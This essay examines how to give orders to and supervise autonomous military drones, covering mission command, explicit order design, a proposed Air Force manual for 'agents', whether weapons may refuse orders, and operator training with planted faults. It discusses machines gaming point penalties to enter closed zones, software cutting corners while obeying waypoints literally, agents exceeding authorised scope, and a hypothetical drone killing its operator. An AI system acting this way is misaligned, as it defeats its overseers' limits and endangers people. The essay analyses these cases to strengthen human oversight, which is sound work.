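A supervisor with the authority to correct a machine still has to tell it what to do. Armies have worked for more than a century on how to give orders to people who will be out of sight when the situation changes, and some officers now hope to command machines in the same way. This is difficult because people interpret orders using a great deal of knowledge that nobody writes down.

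### Why mission command works between people

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, describes the modern form of this method, called mission command. A commander states his intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the situation he wants at its end. Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the circumstances, then do what best serves the intent. The manual calls this disciplined initiative.

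In July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers over Sicily, far from their drop zones. Their orders about where to land were useless, but they knew they were supposed to shield the troops coming ashore. Small groups cut communication lines, blocked roads and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. Some German reports put their number at ten times the real figure.

Orders can be this flexible because soldiers have long training in common. Under the manual, officers should leave out anything that is standard procedure or "commonly understood by the force". Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace the method to a German officer corps that strongly emphasized education and realistic exercises. They quote the military writer Donald Vandergriff, who thinks soldiers have to learn this culture from the start of basic training.

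Soldiers can also ask questions. In April 1864 General Grant told General Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and left the method to him, but asked to see his plan. Sherman answered within a week, repeating the purpose in his own words and adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Grant could see from the answer that Sherman had understood.

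Modern armies have made this exchange routine. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe a confirmation brief, in which subordinates restate the mission and the intent, and a back brief, in which they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. The paper blames the lack of face-to-face briefings for some of the confusion at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, where an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines. According to Slightly East of New's *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods*, the US Air Force theorist John Boyd saw a mission as a contract under which the subordinate could also question whether the task was feasible.

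### What a learning machine lacks

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) examines which principles of mission command apply to machines. Drawing on an earlier assessment by the security scholar Robert Bunker, it concludes that competence and risk acceptance apply, but mutual trust does not. It answers "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, because a machine may manage a simple task but miss what a broad mission implies.

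The answer on trust is right, but it matters less than it seems. A commander can become confident in a machine that cannot trust him in return. Soldiers take more initiative if they trust their commander to stand by them after an honest mistake, but a machine does not need that encouragement. The "yes" for risk acceptance is less convincing. Software can estimate the chance of losing an aircraft, but a person still has to decide how much the mission is worth and answer for the loss.

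Training with AI systems can replace some of what is missing. Marine Corps Gazette (2023) argues that leaders should learn what their AI systems can handle the same way they learn about their Marines, by watching them in exercises. What they learn is reliable only until the next software update, which can change how the system behaves.

Common sense is harder to replace. A summary by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) quotes Bunker's point that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. On most missions, though, machines lack more ordinary knowledge. A soldier who hears that part of his patrol area is closed will assume that somebody closed it for a reason, that he should stay well clear of it, and that he may still look into it from outside. A learning machine will act on these assumptions only if its training happened to cover them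 or the order includes them.

A machine can ask questions about an order only if its designers have given it a way to do so and the link is working. A language model could restate the order fluently, but this would prove little, because the software that flies the aircraft might still do something else. An operator learns more from the route the machine plans to fly, so a back brief, which presents the plan, is more useful with a machine than a confirmation brief, which restates the order.

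Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless want armed forces to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts freely within a commander's intent. Control needs a reliable link, which an enemy will try to jam, and it slows the machine to human speed. Both points are sound, but they do not make control unnecessary. The U.S. Army manual states that "effective command is impossible without control" and says commanders should keep checking on subordinates. A 2017 essay from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, argues that mission command starts with a bias towards delegating and gives officers no tools for deciding where control should lie, and that this will be a serious risk once fully autonomous weapons arrive.

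Simonetti and Tripodi worry about the opposite error. Networks that show a distant headquarters every squad may turn a commander from a coach into a chess player who moves each piece himself. Micromanaging a drone does not hurt its confidence, but an operator with several drones has no time to do it. He has to settle as much as he can beforehand, in an order much more explicit than one he would give to a soldier.

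### The parts of a usable order

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft patrols a square area 40 km on each side, watching for small hostile drones approaching a base from the north-east. It flies at 600 km/h, or 10 km a minute, so one circuit along the edge takes 16 minutes. These figures are invented, but an order for any such patrol has to cover nine things.

An order should first state the goal, in terms that the software can measure. "Patrol the square" gives a task but leaves out the goal, which is to detect drones early enough to warn the base. The order could express that goal as a limit on how long any stretch of the north-eastern edge may go unwatched. Hepworth and colleagues point to JSwarm, a language for commanding groups of robots, as a first step from military phrasing to something a computer can process. JSwarm is modelled on Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language.

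An order needs to set upper and lower limits on the area as well as horizontal boundaries. It also needs an end time, because otherwise a permission may outlast the reason for it.

Forbidden actions need a fixed limit rather than a penalty. If a machine earns one point for each circuit and loses five points for each entry into a closed zone, it will enter the zone when a single entry lets it complete six more circuits. The problem also occurs outside weapons. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, developers reported cases in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authorised scope.

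When instructions conflict, as HAL's did, the machine needs a rule for which one takes priority. A simple ranking is better than nothing, but it fails when the machine works with probabilities. Every flight carries some risk of collision, so a machine that put avoiding collisions above all else would never take off. The order therefore needs a threshold, such as a maximum collision risk of one in a million for any manoeuvre. The machine can then use its other goals to choose among the manoeuvres that meet the threshold.

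Spaceflight offers a clear example of preparing for a lost link. On 6 April 2026 NASA's Orion spacecraft passed behind the Moon with its crew and lost contact with Earth for about 40 minutes. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* argues that people should set the purpose, the limits and the room for local decisions before contact is lost and, once it returns, check which permissions are still valid. Hepworth and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the researcher Devitt for instructions modelled on the directives patients write in case they can no longer speak for themselves.

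In war, however, an enemy can break the link on purpose. If the aircraft had more freedom to fire after losing contact, jamming could trigger an attack. If it always flew straight home, jamming would end the patrol. It is safest to let the aircraft continue for a limited time with no new permissions.

The order should also state when the machine must ask. The U.S. Army tells soldiers to consult their commander if time permits, but to act within his intent if they are in doubt and an opportunity is about to pass. That advice relies on the soldiers' judgement. For a machine, it makes sense to reverse the advice when an action can't be undone, so that the machine waits if it is in doubt.

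An order to stop has to specify a safe state for the aircraft to reach, such as circling at a particular point. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a logistics system whose main screen shows that it has stopped while a program it delegated work to keeps redirecting shipments. Stopping in time means detecting the problem, deciding, sending the command and confirming from an independent record that it worked, all before the harm occurs.

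Finally, the order should state who may change it. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* discusses whether drones that accompany fighters should answer only to a nearby pilot or to an air operations centre. The pilot and the centre could easily both send instructions to the same drone. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) raises a related question about air taxis, which may be able to calculate a new route in flight before anyone has decided who can authorise them to take it. A developer who updates the software may also effectively change an order, because the new version may carry out the same words differently.

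### A patrol that loses a corner

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) uses a patrol of this kind to show how machines differ from people. Major Greg Search is a US Air Force test pilot and the first in that service to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to work with crewed ones. In his example, one corner of the patrol area becomes unavailable. A person hardly notices the change, but it gives the software many more options, and the software may cut the corner to cover more ground.

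The geometry of the patrol area may explain this. If an officer closes a 10 km by 10 km square in the north-eastern corner because helicopters are carrying wounded soldiers through it, the area becomes L-shaped. Its edge is still 160 km long, because the two new sides are as long as the two they replace, and a pilot would simply follow the new edge.

A straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the original square, but it may leave an L-shaped area. If the aircraft flies directly from one end of the new edge to the other, it covers 14 km instead of 20, saves 35 seconds and goes straight through the helicopters' airspace. Software that learned in rectangular areas to check only its waypoints, the points it flies between, would not detect the problem, because both waypoints are permitted. The machine would follow the order "keep all waypoints inside the area" literally but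 defeat its purpose.

The software could also stay out of the corner and still fail. If it earns points for ground covered, it might avoid the whole north-eastern quarter of the square, where the awkward boundary slows it down. It could still patrol 1,200 of the 1,500 square kilometres that remain open, or 80%, and do so more often than before. But hostile drones come from the north-east, so it would no longer be watching the area that matters most.

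An order that prevents both failures might look like this:

| Part | Order |
|---|---|
| Goal | Detect small drones from the north-east early enough to warn the base. Look into the closed corner from outside at least every 20 minutes. |
| Area | The 40 km square between 3,000 and 5,000 metres, without the closed corner. The whole flight path must stay inside, not only the waypoints. |
| Time | 02:00 to 06:00, then return to base. The corner stays closed until the duty officer reopens it. |
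| Forbidden actions | Entering the closed corner, following a drone out of the area, using any weapon. |
| Priority | Keep the risk of collision below the set threshold, then stay out of the closed corner, then stay inside the area, then keep watch. |
| Lost link | Continue for 10 minutes within the same limits, then circle in the south-west. Return to base after another 20 minutes. |
| When to ask | If it cannot keep the 20-minute watch, or if obeying one limit would break another. Until someone answers, circle in the south-west. |
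| How to stop | Fly to the south-western holding point and circle. The base's radar confirms that it has arrived. |
| Who may change the order | The operator may change the route. Only the duty officer may change the area, the time or the priorities. |

The officer must also consider where the aircraft is when he closes the corner. If it is at the far tip, it has to fly 10 km to get out, so he must give it at least a minute's notice. He should then ask it to show the new boundary and its next circuit on the map, so that he can see, before the aircraft gets there, whether the planned route crosses the corner.

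### The first live flight

The software in Search's tests is meant to run on different aircraft, possibly from different services and allies. On its first live flight in a collaborative combat aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and airspeed and stay within an area on a map. It had to work out which way to turn. Search notes that this would be easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot.

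The direction of the turn matters because a fast aircraft needs a lot of room. At 600 km/h in a 45-degree bank, a turn has a radius of about 2.8 km, so reversing course takes the aircraft 5.7 km to one side. If it is flying along a boundary 4 km away, it will end up 1.7 km outside if it turns towards the boundary, but stay inside if it turns away.

When the aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, he took over and sent it to a safe heading planned in advance, to reduce the chance that it would turn unexpectedly and cause a collision. He also had an expert on call, and he points out that combat operators will not have such controlled conditions.

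### A manual for supervising agents

Search concludes that the Air Force needs a manual for supervising "agents", his word for software that chooses its own actions. Air Combat Command has already drafted three volumes of operating rules for the new aircraft, but he finds no guidance that helps an operator judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". His manual would cover all aircraft that run such software, just as the Air Force's manuals for flight testing and patient evacuation already apply across aircraft types. At present, he says, a problem like the lost corner would lead to a change in Air Force rules or in one aircraft's manual, or would go unfixed. With a common manual, one unit could diagnose the behaviour and share the lesson with everyone else.

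He rejects three alternatives. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the aircraft, but he thinks the people who fight with these machines should decide what is useful. A manual that merely told operators to expect the unexpected would be too vague to help. Directive 3000.09 is too general for such detail.

The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the machine. A pilot who has flown close air support in the F-16 for twenty years might struggle to switch to the B-2 bomber, but software does not have a comparable career behind it. Search suggests that an agent trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of a different shape. The L-shaped patrol shows how this could happen.

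It would also state risk as a probability. Simulators could map how reliable the agent is at each task in different conditions. These numbers would be useful because people are bad at adding up small risks. In the square, the patrol aircraft makes four turns per circuit and 15 circuits in four hours, or 60 turns. If one turn in 1,000 goes wrong, the chance of a night without a bad turn is 0.999^60, or 94%. The L-shape has six turns per circuit, or 90 in all. An error rate of 3% per turn sounds tolerable there, but it makes the chance of a night without a bad turn 0.97^90, or 6%.

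The probabilities would be only as accurate as the simulator's match to the battlefield. Search admits this and warns that a software bug could undermine even ten thousand years of perfect training data. Each probability should therefore come with the software version and conditions to which it applies.

Finally, he wants a task's difficulty rating to depend partly on how much attention the operator can give it. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send only one command every five minutes. In that time the patrol aircraft would fly 50 km, more than the width of its patrol area. The manual should therefore class the same patrol as harder when its operator is busy flying a fighter than when he is at a desk.

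### When to treat a surprise as a fault

The most disputable part of the proposal is that operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits. Under current procedures, a machine should do only what it was programmed to do, and the operator treats anything else as a malfunction. Search accepts this approach for software that follows fixed rules. But he thinks that applying it to an agent wastes what the Air Force is paying for, the ability to find solutions that the operator did not foresee.

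His own flight supports the older rule. He saw a turn he did not want and overrode it without waiting to find out whether it was justified. He does not describe any flight in which a surprising action turned out better than the expected one. The older rule is also quick to apply and requires no understanding of the software. An operator who has learned that the agent's choice may be better than their own could easily excuse a real fault, which would be a new form of automation bias.

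The two rules can be compared with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a surprising action is a fault, *F* the cost of letting a fault continue and *I* the cost of interrupting a good action. Interrupting is better when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *I*, or *p* > *I* ÷ (*I* + *F*)

Suppose that in 1,000 turns the agent makes 10 faulty turns, all of which surprise the operator, and 50 good turns that also surprise him. The chance that a surprise is a fault is then 10 ÷ 60, or 17%, so Search would be right that most surprises are harmless. But if another aircraft is nearby and a fault would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless interruption, the operator should interrupt whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.1%. In empty sky, where a fault might do only twice as much harm, he should interrupt only above 33%. At a 17% chance of a fault, he should therefore stop the turn when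 another aircraft is nearby and allow it in empty sky.

Judging a surprise also takes time. Suppose the operator needs 3 seconds to notice the turn, 8 to compare it with the map and the order, 4 to decide and 3 to send a command, or 18 seconds in all. If the aircraft is heading straight for a boundary 8 km away, it must begin to turn 2.8 km before the line, so he has 31 seconds, which is enough. If it is heading for another aircraft 8 km away that is approaching at the same speed, they will meet in 24 seconds. Only 6 seconds remain after he sends the command, in which the aircraft can move about 175 metres sideways. If he skips the judgement and immediately sends the aircraft to a prepared heading, it has 18 seconds and can move about 1.4 km.

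Even with enough time, the operator needs to know which boundary the aircraft is using, what it has detected, what else is flying nearby and what it will do next. Knowing what it will do next is the most valuable, because an operator who sees a planned turn beforehand is much less likely to be surprised by it. The U.S. Army already expects subordinates, where possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander forbids it. This corresponds to level 6 on the scale of automation, which gives the human a limited time to veto an action.

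Search's rule is therefore better suited to the debriefing after a flight and to moments when there is time to spare. The operator should interrupt first when he is busy or when the aircraft is near other aircraft or a forbidden zone. If he records every interruption, engineers can later replay the flight in a simulator to check whether the agent chose well, and if it did, the manual can allow that choice next time. An air force can also give an agent limited latitude, for example by letting the patrol aircraft choose any route inside the area that avoids the closed corner. Search therefore overstates the choice when it argues that an air force unwilling to give agents latitude should simply buy remote-controlled drones.

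### Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

Search's agents would leave the choice of targets and the use of weapons to people. The designers of an armed machine have to decide whether it may ever decline a person's order to fire.

One argument for letting machines refuse orders is that the US Army already wants subordinates to depart from orders that no longer serve the commander's intent when they cannot reach the commander. Wood describes a "disciplined initiative test", which Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College proposed as a benchmark for autonomous weapons. A system would pass if it changed its orders for a justified reason, to achieve a greater aim. Another argument is that the person giving the order may be tired, misinformed or an impostor. In 2015 American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Madison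 and colleagues attribute the attack to inadequate intelligence and poor communication. A weapon with a correct list of protected sites might have held its fire.

One objection is that justified disobedience requires judgement that machines lack. Wood calls the imaginary drone that killed its operator a clear failure, but also sees it as "reaching toward" the kind of initiative that Hill and Thompson want. This stretches the idea too far, because the Army requires initiative to stay within the commander's intent. But the example does show that there is little difference between a machine that improves on its orders and one that gets rid of the person giving them.

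Responsibility is another difficulty. Even mission command gives soldiers no general right to disobey. The Forge's *mission command unfinished business* places the Australian version within the duty to follow lawful orders. A soldier who refuses an order may have to defend his choice before a court, which a machine cannot do. If a machine's refusal left a base undefended, the people killed would have had no say in the criteria its programmers chose for refusing. An enemy who learned those criteria could exploit them, for example by marking a missile launcher as an ambulance.

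Refusals would often be wrong as well. Suppose that five in every 1,000 orders to fire are mistaken, and that the weapon refuses four of them but also refuses 2% of the sound ones. It would refuse about 24 orders, 20 of them wrongly. Preventing four mistaken attacks is worth 20 short delays when the target is a building that will still be there in an hour, but not when it is a missile 50 seconds away.

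Letting a machine refuse orders to act, but never orders to stop, would be a useful rule for weapons, though it is incomplete. When HAL would not open the doors for Bowman, it was refusing to act, and this could have killed him.

A narrower power would avoid most of these problems. The weapon could refuse an order to fire only when the order breaks a limit that an authorised person set earlier, such as a list of hospitals or the edge of the patrol area. It would have to report the conflict at once, and whoever set the limit could lift it. The weapon would then follow an officer's standing order over a sergeant's later one, without judging for itself what is right. A commander with the authority to take a hospital off the list could still attack it, but he would have to remove it deliberately and under his own name.

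## Training the operators

An order with clear limits helps only if the operator notices when the machine exceeds them. Hawley, the psychologist who warned the Army about Patriot in 1992, concluded from 35 years of work with the system that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The crew can stop a launch, but if they do not know when to stop one, the outcome will be the same as if nobody were at the console.

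The US military has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

### What the Army changed after 2003, and what it did not

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to Hawley's investigation of the shootdowns.

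Before the war, Patriot training was short and aimed mainly at certifying crews for the duty roster. The Army's board of inquiry criticised its emphasis on "rote drills". A crew that performed the drills correctly counted as ready, even if it could not judge a doubtful track. Hawley thinks such training makes operators brittle in the same way as Patriot's software, because they can handle little beyond the cases they have rehearsed.

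After the 2003 incidents, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions, included similar incidents in the training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification of a track. But it did not make courses or unit training much longer, and it mostly added the new material to old curricula. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar incidents were still occurring in tests of new Patriot software when Hawley wrote in 2017, especially when a test departed from its script.

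Hawley also doubts that better training would be enough. He no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Simulators are of limited help because operators are most needed in extreme situations, which are the hardest to reproduce.

He still recommends longer training built around "tough cases". This is consistent, since training can improve a crew without making it reliable. An armed force therefore should not count on a good course to make up for a bad division of work or a four-hour watch over a screen on which little happens.

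### Learning to operate and learning to supervise

In August 2025 a sergeant in the US Army National Guard, who was not a pilot, learned to command a Black Hawk helicopter from a tablet in less than an hour. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes the flights he commanded during an exercise in Michigan. From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, he planned and ran a supply flight 70 nautical miles (130 km) away. He then had the helicopter fly in a racetrack pattern while soldiers parachuted from it at two altitudes. On another flight, the helicopter hovered steadily while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound (about 1,300 kg) water tank.

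The training time reported in *Guardsman learns to fly autonomous Black Hawk in less than an hour* (Fletcher, 2025) comes from the company, which is trying to sell the helicopter. The claim is still plausible because the software does the flying, so the sergeant did not need the hand skills that pilots take years to acquire. He had to learn how to tell the helicopter where to go and what to do there.

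The sergeant was operating the helicopter, whereas supervising a machine means noticing when it is not doing what it should and knowing what to do next. Could he have told, from a boat 130 km away, that the helicopter was reporting a false position? What would the helicopter have done if the tablet had lost contact while parachutists stood at the door? Lockheed Martin's account mentions no fault that he had to handle. Murray's *Regular soldier flies remote-control Black Hawk chopper* reports that a standby pilot, who could take over, was on board for safety.

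The Army is still learning what a supervisor of such a helicopter would need to know. Military Times' *US Army to demo first crew-free Black Hawk* (2026) reported in March that the Army had received its first Black Hawk of this kind. Test pilots and engineers were to spend the following months testing how well people could control it from the ground and how it performed in complex scenarios. The head of Sikorsky, which makes the Black Hawk, told Defense Daily that the experiments would probably inform the Army's tactics and procedures.

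Simple controls are an advantage if an armed force uses the training time they save to teach operators to handle faults and take over from the machine. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead treated Patriot's automation as a reason to train its crews less.

### A course in seven stages

The proposed course below would teach the sergeant at the air base to supervise the drones that patrol its fence. It is not an existing military syllabus. It covers normal operation before faults because trainees need to know what a normal night looks like before they can recognise anything unusual.

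| Stage | Aim | Exercises | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How the drone senses and decides | Predict what it will report | Look at raw thermal images, say what the software will report, then check | Explaining the drone's behaviour as if it were a person |
| 2. Known limits | Say when its reports are worth little | Walk, crawl and hide in front of the camera, in clear air and in fog | Trusting every function because one works well |
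| 3. Normal operation | Give orders, and know what an uneventful night looks like | Run whole patrols and predict each drone's next move | Memorising a sequence of buttons |
| 4. Recognising faults | Notice both wrong reports and missing ones | Run patrols with and without planted faults, unannounced | Looking only for the last fault encountered |
| 5. Taking over | Guard the fence with some or all of the automation off | Lose one aid at a time, then finish with fixed cameras and guards on foot | Steering well but losing track of where everything is |
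| 6. Crew communication | Make sure everybody knows what the machine is doing | Hand over a shift, repeat orders back, contradict a superior | Assuming that everybody knows the mode |
| 7. Jamming, deception and overload | Make sensible decisions with bad evidence or too much of it | Lose the link, face decoys, receive ten alarms at once | Approving everything, or switching everything off |

### Understanding the drone and its limits

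People tend to predict a machine's behaviour by asking what they would do in its place. *Human-Machine Teaming* (Dubrow and Orvis, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car next to a truck that is swaying in the wind. A human driver would change lanes, but the car stays in the middle of its lane and gives no sign that it has noticed the truck. If the passenger grabs the wheel, he may steer into an obstacle that only the car had detected.

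Dubrow and Orvis recommend training in perspective-taking, which means deliberately trying to see a situation from another's point of view. They borrow the idea from research on teams whose members come from different cultures, and they have no experiment showing that it works with machines. The comparison is also imperfect, because a drone has sensors and software rather than a point of view it can explain, as a foreign colleague could. The sergeant will probably learn more from an exercise in which he sees only the data the drone receives and has to predict its report. After thirty thermal images of people behind wet canvas, he should know whether the drone can find them.

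In the second stage, the sergeant should judge each function separately. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *There's no "I" in HAT* that people may trust a combat drone to fly and avoid obstacles but not to identify enemies. The sergeant could write a card with separate entries for holding a route, spotting a standing person, spotting a crawling person and telling a person from a deer, each in clear air and in fog. The card should list the software's version number.

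Both papers also suggest that people with a high propensity to trust will cope better with unannounced updates. This may be good advice for an office assistant but is doubtful for a weapon. Dubrow and Orvis themselves say that agreeable people may accept an AI's decisions without fully understanding how it reached them, which a supervisor should not do.

In the third stage the sergeant runs ordinary patrols, including some long and dull ones. Before each drone acts, he says what he expects it to do, so that he notices when his understanding is wrong. Hawley advises building trust through experience in this way and treating it as specific to the situation. After a month of clear nights, the sergeant still knows little about how far to trust the drone in fog.

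### Practising with failures

A laboratory experiment published in 2008 supports deliberately exposing operators to automation faults during training. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers measured how much of the available information participants checked before accepting a recommendation. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training were significantly less complacent, though the training might not remove complacency entirely. Participants who followed false recommendations tended to check the least.

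The effect seems to be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey split 24 trainees into two groups. One group trained with an alarm system that sometimes missed a fault, and the other was only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses later watched the plant more carefully and overlooked fewer faults when the alarm stayed silent. But they did not check the system's diagnoses any more carefully, and they followed wrong ones as often as the other group. A sergeant who has learned that the drone can miss an intruder may still believe it when it labels an intruder as a deer.

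Wrong answers are also more dangerous than an obvious breakdown. In another experiment, a diagnostic aid worked perfectly for several trials and then either stopped working or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than losing the aid did. Instructors should therefore mostly plant faults that leave the machine apparently working, rather than rely on outages, which are easy to stage.

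*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reaches more pessimistic conclusions. It finds that experts as well as beginners become complacent, that simple practice cannot overcome this, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These findings conflict with the experiments less than they appear to. In ordinary practice the machine mostly works, which may well increase complacency, whereas planted failures let people see it go wrong. Training can also reduce a bias without preventing it. However, the experiments are small, and a laboratory session cannot show whether operators would still check more carefully after six months of uneventful night shifts.

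An instructor has to plant faults because trainees would hardly ever meet one by chance. If the drone's recognition software fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that a trainee sees a failure in 40 hours of practice is

1 − 0.999^40 = 0.04, or 4%

But if every session contains a fault, trainees will search for it, which they won't do on a real night. They may also become too suspicious of the machine. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that bad experiences with an aid affected people more strongly than good ones. An operator who has met ten failures in a week might start taking over from machines that are working properly. Hawley warns that too little trust is also dangerous, because an operator who won't let the system run on its own can be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

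In twelve sessions, an instructor might plant two missed intruders, two wrong labels and one outage, and leave seven sessions without a fault. The instructor should not reveal which sessions had faults until the debrief, which should cover needless takeovers as well as missed faults. At the end of the course, the instructor should tell trainees how often the drone fails in real use.

### Taking over and keeping the skill

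The fifth stage should concentrate on the skills that people lose. Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied this loss in airline flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the required speed, altitude or course.

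According to Inside Science, the researchers removed the automation in steps. With the autopilot off, pilots steered by hand but still followed the computer's instructions. With the flight director off as well, they had to work out what to do from their instruments. Finally the researchers switched everything off, and the pilots had to do what Casner called "flat-out intellectual work", keeping track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

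Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots' hand control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. But their thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had weakened.

This seems to contradict Bainbridge, who expected the ability to judge the size and timing of adjustments to be among the first skills operators lose. The difference may come from the machines, since an aircraft responds within seconds and a pilot can correct by feel, while even manual control of a slow chemical plant is partly a thinking skill.

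Casner's pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. The guardsman on Lake Huron never did, so he has no manual flying skill to retain. A force that trains only tablet operators will need someone else, or another machine, to fly the helicopter when its software can't.

The sergeant should therefore practise steering until he can do it well, then spend most of his remaining manual training on keeping track of the situation. The instructor can turn off the map and have him mark the drones' positions on paper every five minutes, then compare his marks with the recording.

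Doing a task manually can also help people monitor its automation better afterwards. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants used a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it failed. All groups did this poorly for the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In a second group, participants did so only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard, while control groups left the task automated throughout. When the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more failures than before.

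The simulation ended about 40 minutes later, so it cannot show how long the benefit would have lasted on a real shift. To be safe, a unit could repeat the manual period after every 40 minutes of automation, but its operators would then spend 10 minutes in every 50, a fifth of the shift, on manual work. It could reduce that time by giving the manual period only to operators whose attention had slipped, but it would then need a way to measure attention. The method suits a patrol drone much better than a missile battery, because the battery's crew cannot use an incoming missile for manual practice.

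### Crews, jamming and overload

In the sixth stage, a crew can practise a simple way to prevent misunderstandings like the one over the order to ready the Patriot launchers near Karbala. Whoever receives an order repeats it, then states the machine's mode and the effect he expects. A battery operator would answer that he was bringing his launchers to ready, and that the system was in automatic mode and would therefore fire. A director who had only wanted to prepare could then cancel the order.

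The instructor should also give two crew members conflicting information, for example by showing the junior one the correct mode on a display and telling the senior one that the machine is in a different mode. If the junior notices the discrepancy and keeps quiet, the crew has found a weakness that technical training would not reveal.

Crews also need time together. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study of how the US Army might integrate soldiers and AI, begins with how hard it is to build cohesive small units. In the best units, soldiers can recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and the best staffs gradually absorb their commander's style. RAND expects the Army to draw on civilian experience with AI, but with substantial adaptation. Its description of good units supports Hawley's complaint that Patriot operators are moved on too soon.

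In the last stage, the instructor simulates an enemy. He might gradually shift the drone's reported position by 300 metres, so that the map shows it over the fence while its camera shows a road. He might place a heated dummy at the northern fence while somebody cuts through the southern one, or send ten alarms at once. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, the sergeant needs five minutes to check them all and has to decide which possible threat could do the most harm in the meantime. Some trainees will approve whatever the drone proposes, while others will switch the drones off and lose the help they need most.

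Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, has said that simulations and exercises will be key to boosting operators' trust in uncrewed wingmen, Defense News reports. I agree with the method, but training should not always increase trust. After an exercise with jamming, for example, a good operator should trust the machine less in some conditions than before.

These last two stages have less experimental support than practice with faults. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited application to the real world.

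### One session in the simulator

This session belongs to the fourth stage, with a little of the fifth. The sergeant supervises two unarmed drones, A over the northern fence and B over the southern. A corporal watches the fixed cameras and answers the radio. Two guards walk along the northern fence and pass under drone A every five minutes, and the drone's software should report them each time. In the planted fault, the software stops reporting people, but the video continues and the status light stays green.

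| Minute | What happens | What the sergeant should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The instructor gives the order and announces light fog | Say what each drone will do and what it might miss |
| 3–12 | Drone A reports the guards at minutes 5 and 10 | Learn the normal pattern |
| 12 | The fault begins | Nothing, since there is no sign of it yet |
| 15 | The guards pass under drone A without a report | Notice, and look at the video |
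| 17–19 | The gate calls about a lost delivery driver | Let the corporal deal with it |
| 20 | The guards pass again without a report | Declare drone A unreliable and watch its video himself |
| 23 | A fixed camera shows a man at the northern fence | Send the guards and inform the guardroom |
| 26 | The man gets through, unless the guards have reached him | Direct the search |
| 27 | The instructor cuts the link to drone A | Move drone B, and use the fixed cameras and guards |
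| 35 | Drone A returns with a green light | Have the guards walk under it before relying on it again |
| 40 | The session ends | |

The debrief takes another 20 minutes. For the first five, the sergeant describes what he thought was happening. He does this before he sees the recording, because afterwards he will find it hard to remember what he had not known.

They then watch the recording for seven minutes. Suppose the sergeant stopped relying on drone A at minute 24, 12 minutes after the fault began, when the corporal pointed out the man on the fixed camera. Nobody could have noticed the fault in the first three minutes, because no one had passed under the drone. The sergeant could have noticed it in the next nine, when guards twice walked through the picture on his screen without a label. When the instructor asks why he did not react, he says that the light was green. The light shows only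 that the software is running, not that it is recognising anybody.

For the next five minutes they work out a better rule. If a healthy drone reports the guards on 95% of their passes, a single miss has a 5% chance of being harmless bad luck. With 12 passes an hour, that would happen about once every 100 minutes, too often to justify a takeover each time. Two misses in a row have a chance of

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

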